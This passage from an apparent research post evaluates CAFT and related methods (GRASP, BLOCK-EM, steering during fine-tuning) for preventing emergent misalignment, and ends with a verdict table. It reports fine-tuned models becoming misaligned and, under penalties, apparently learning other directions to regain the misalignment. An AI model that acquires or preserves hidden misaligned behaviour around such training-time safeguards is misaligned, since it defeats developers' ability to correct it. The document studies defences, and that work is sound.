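Some evidence does suggest that the meaning of features matters. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on medical records to predict deaths. Blocking SAE features that seemed to reflect artifacts in the records improved its predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse. The second result is unsurprising, since those features are relevant to predicting deaths. Blocking random features, or features chosen by an automatic score, would have better tested how much it helps to choose features by their meaning.

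Understanding probably produced part of CAFT's gain, since it preserved performance on the task, but later methods have worked without it. Researchers may still need it to decide whether a pattern is bad. Even Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that people inspect the patterns GRASP finds and judge whether they are worth removing.

### How close this is to a real training run

The models are fairly large, but the data is artificial, and few companies want a model that writes insecure code. The problem may also be less common than its fame suggests. Nadaf cites a replication attempt that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models.

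Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used more ordinary data, though they still had to select posts to create a political imbalance. They trained a small model on financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it from right-leaning posts. The chance of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics rose from 0.336 to 0.473. GRASP limited it to 0.397. They also tried removing a direction from the activations, as CAFT does, but chose the direction automatically and nobody interpreted it. This only reduced the chance to 0.459.

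Real training runs can last longer, which may make CAFT much less effective. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested a related method that penalises a model for strengthening 20 SAE features. They chose the features by checking that each could both cause and repair misalignment, and random features didn't work as well. In one pass through the data, the method reduced misalignment by up to 95%. When training continued, the misalignment gradually returned, apparently because the model learned to use other directions. CAFT removes its directions completely instead of penalising them, so it may hold up better, but a model could still learn to use others.

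It is also unclear whether a company could reuse the same directions on new datasets. Ustaomeroglu and Qu took features from a model trained on bad financial advice, and these features worked on six kinds of harmful data. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that removing a direction found with insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice more misaligned. The two results come from different models and methods. Until somebody explains why the results differ, a careful company would have to repeat CAFT's first three steps for every new dataset.

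Steering too strongly during fine-tuning can also backfire. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice while steering it away from the misaligned direction, and misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%. They think the model compensated by moving further along that direction. An engineer could easily confuse this method with CAFT, which works differently. If the activation along d is 3, CAFT sets it to 0, while subtracting a fixed 4 would leave −1, an offset that training could learn to counteract.

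Companies don't seem close to using such methods. According to *Conditional misalignment*, they don't commonly use two related defences, penalties for drift and steering during training, when training the models they release. The best argument that someone will eventually need CAFT is still Marks's case of a model learning something that people can't see in its answers. An experiment to test this would hide the side effect from the people choosing the directions and compare their choices with GRASP's.

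### The verdicts

| Question | Verdict on CAFT | Would two reasonable judges disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Under which definition is it actionable? | Orgad and colleagues': yes, and high on both scales. Recourse and symmetries: no. It counts as interpretability even on the narrow view | No, once they have agreed on a definition |
| Who can act on it? | People who fine-tune a model and can change its activations | No |
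| Which decision changes, and by how much? | How to fine-tune on data with a suspected side effect. CAFT is worth using if avoiding a point of misalignment is worth more than 2.6 points on the task | **Yes**, about how bad a misaligned answer is |
| Would something simpler do as well? | Yes, 100 harmless examples. If nobody may change the data, CAFT beats ordinary fine-tuning but probably not GRASP | **Yes**, about whether the restriction on data is reasonable |
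| Did the understanding produce the gain? | Partly. It saved the task, but other ways of choosing directions also work | **Yes**, about whether a method counts as a success for understanding once others can do without it |
| Does the test track the real problem? | Weakly. The models are realistic, but the data is artificial, and longer training may undo the effect | **Yes**, about how much to expect from a longer run on ordinary data |
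| Will somebody need it later? | Possibly, for side effects that people can't see in a model's answers | **Yes**, about how likely such cases are |
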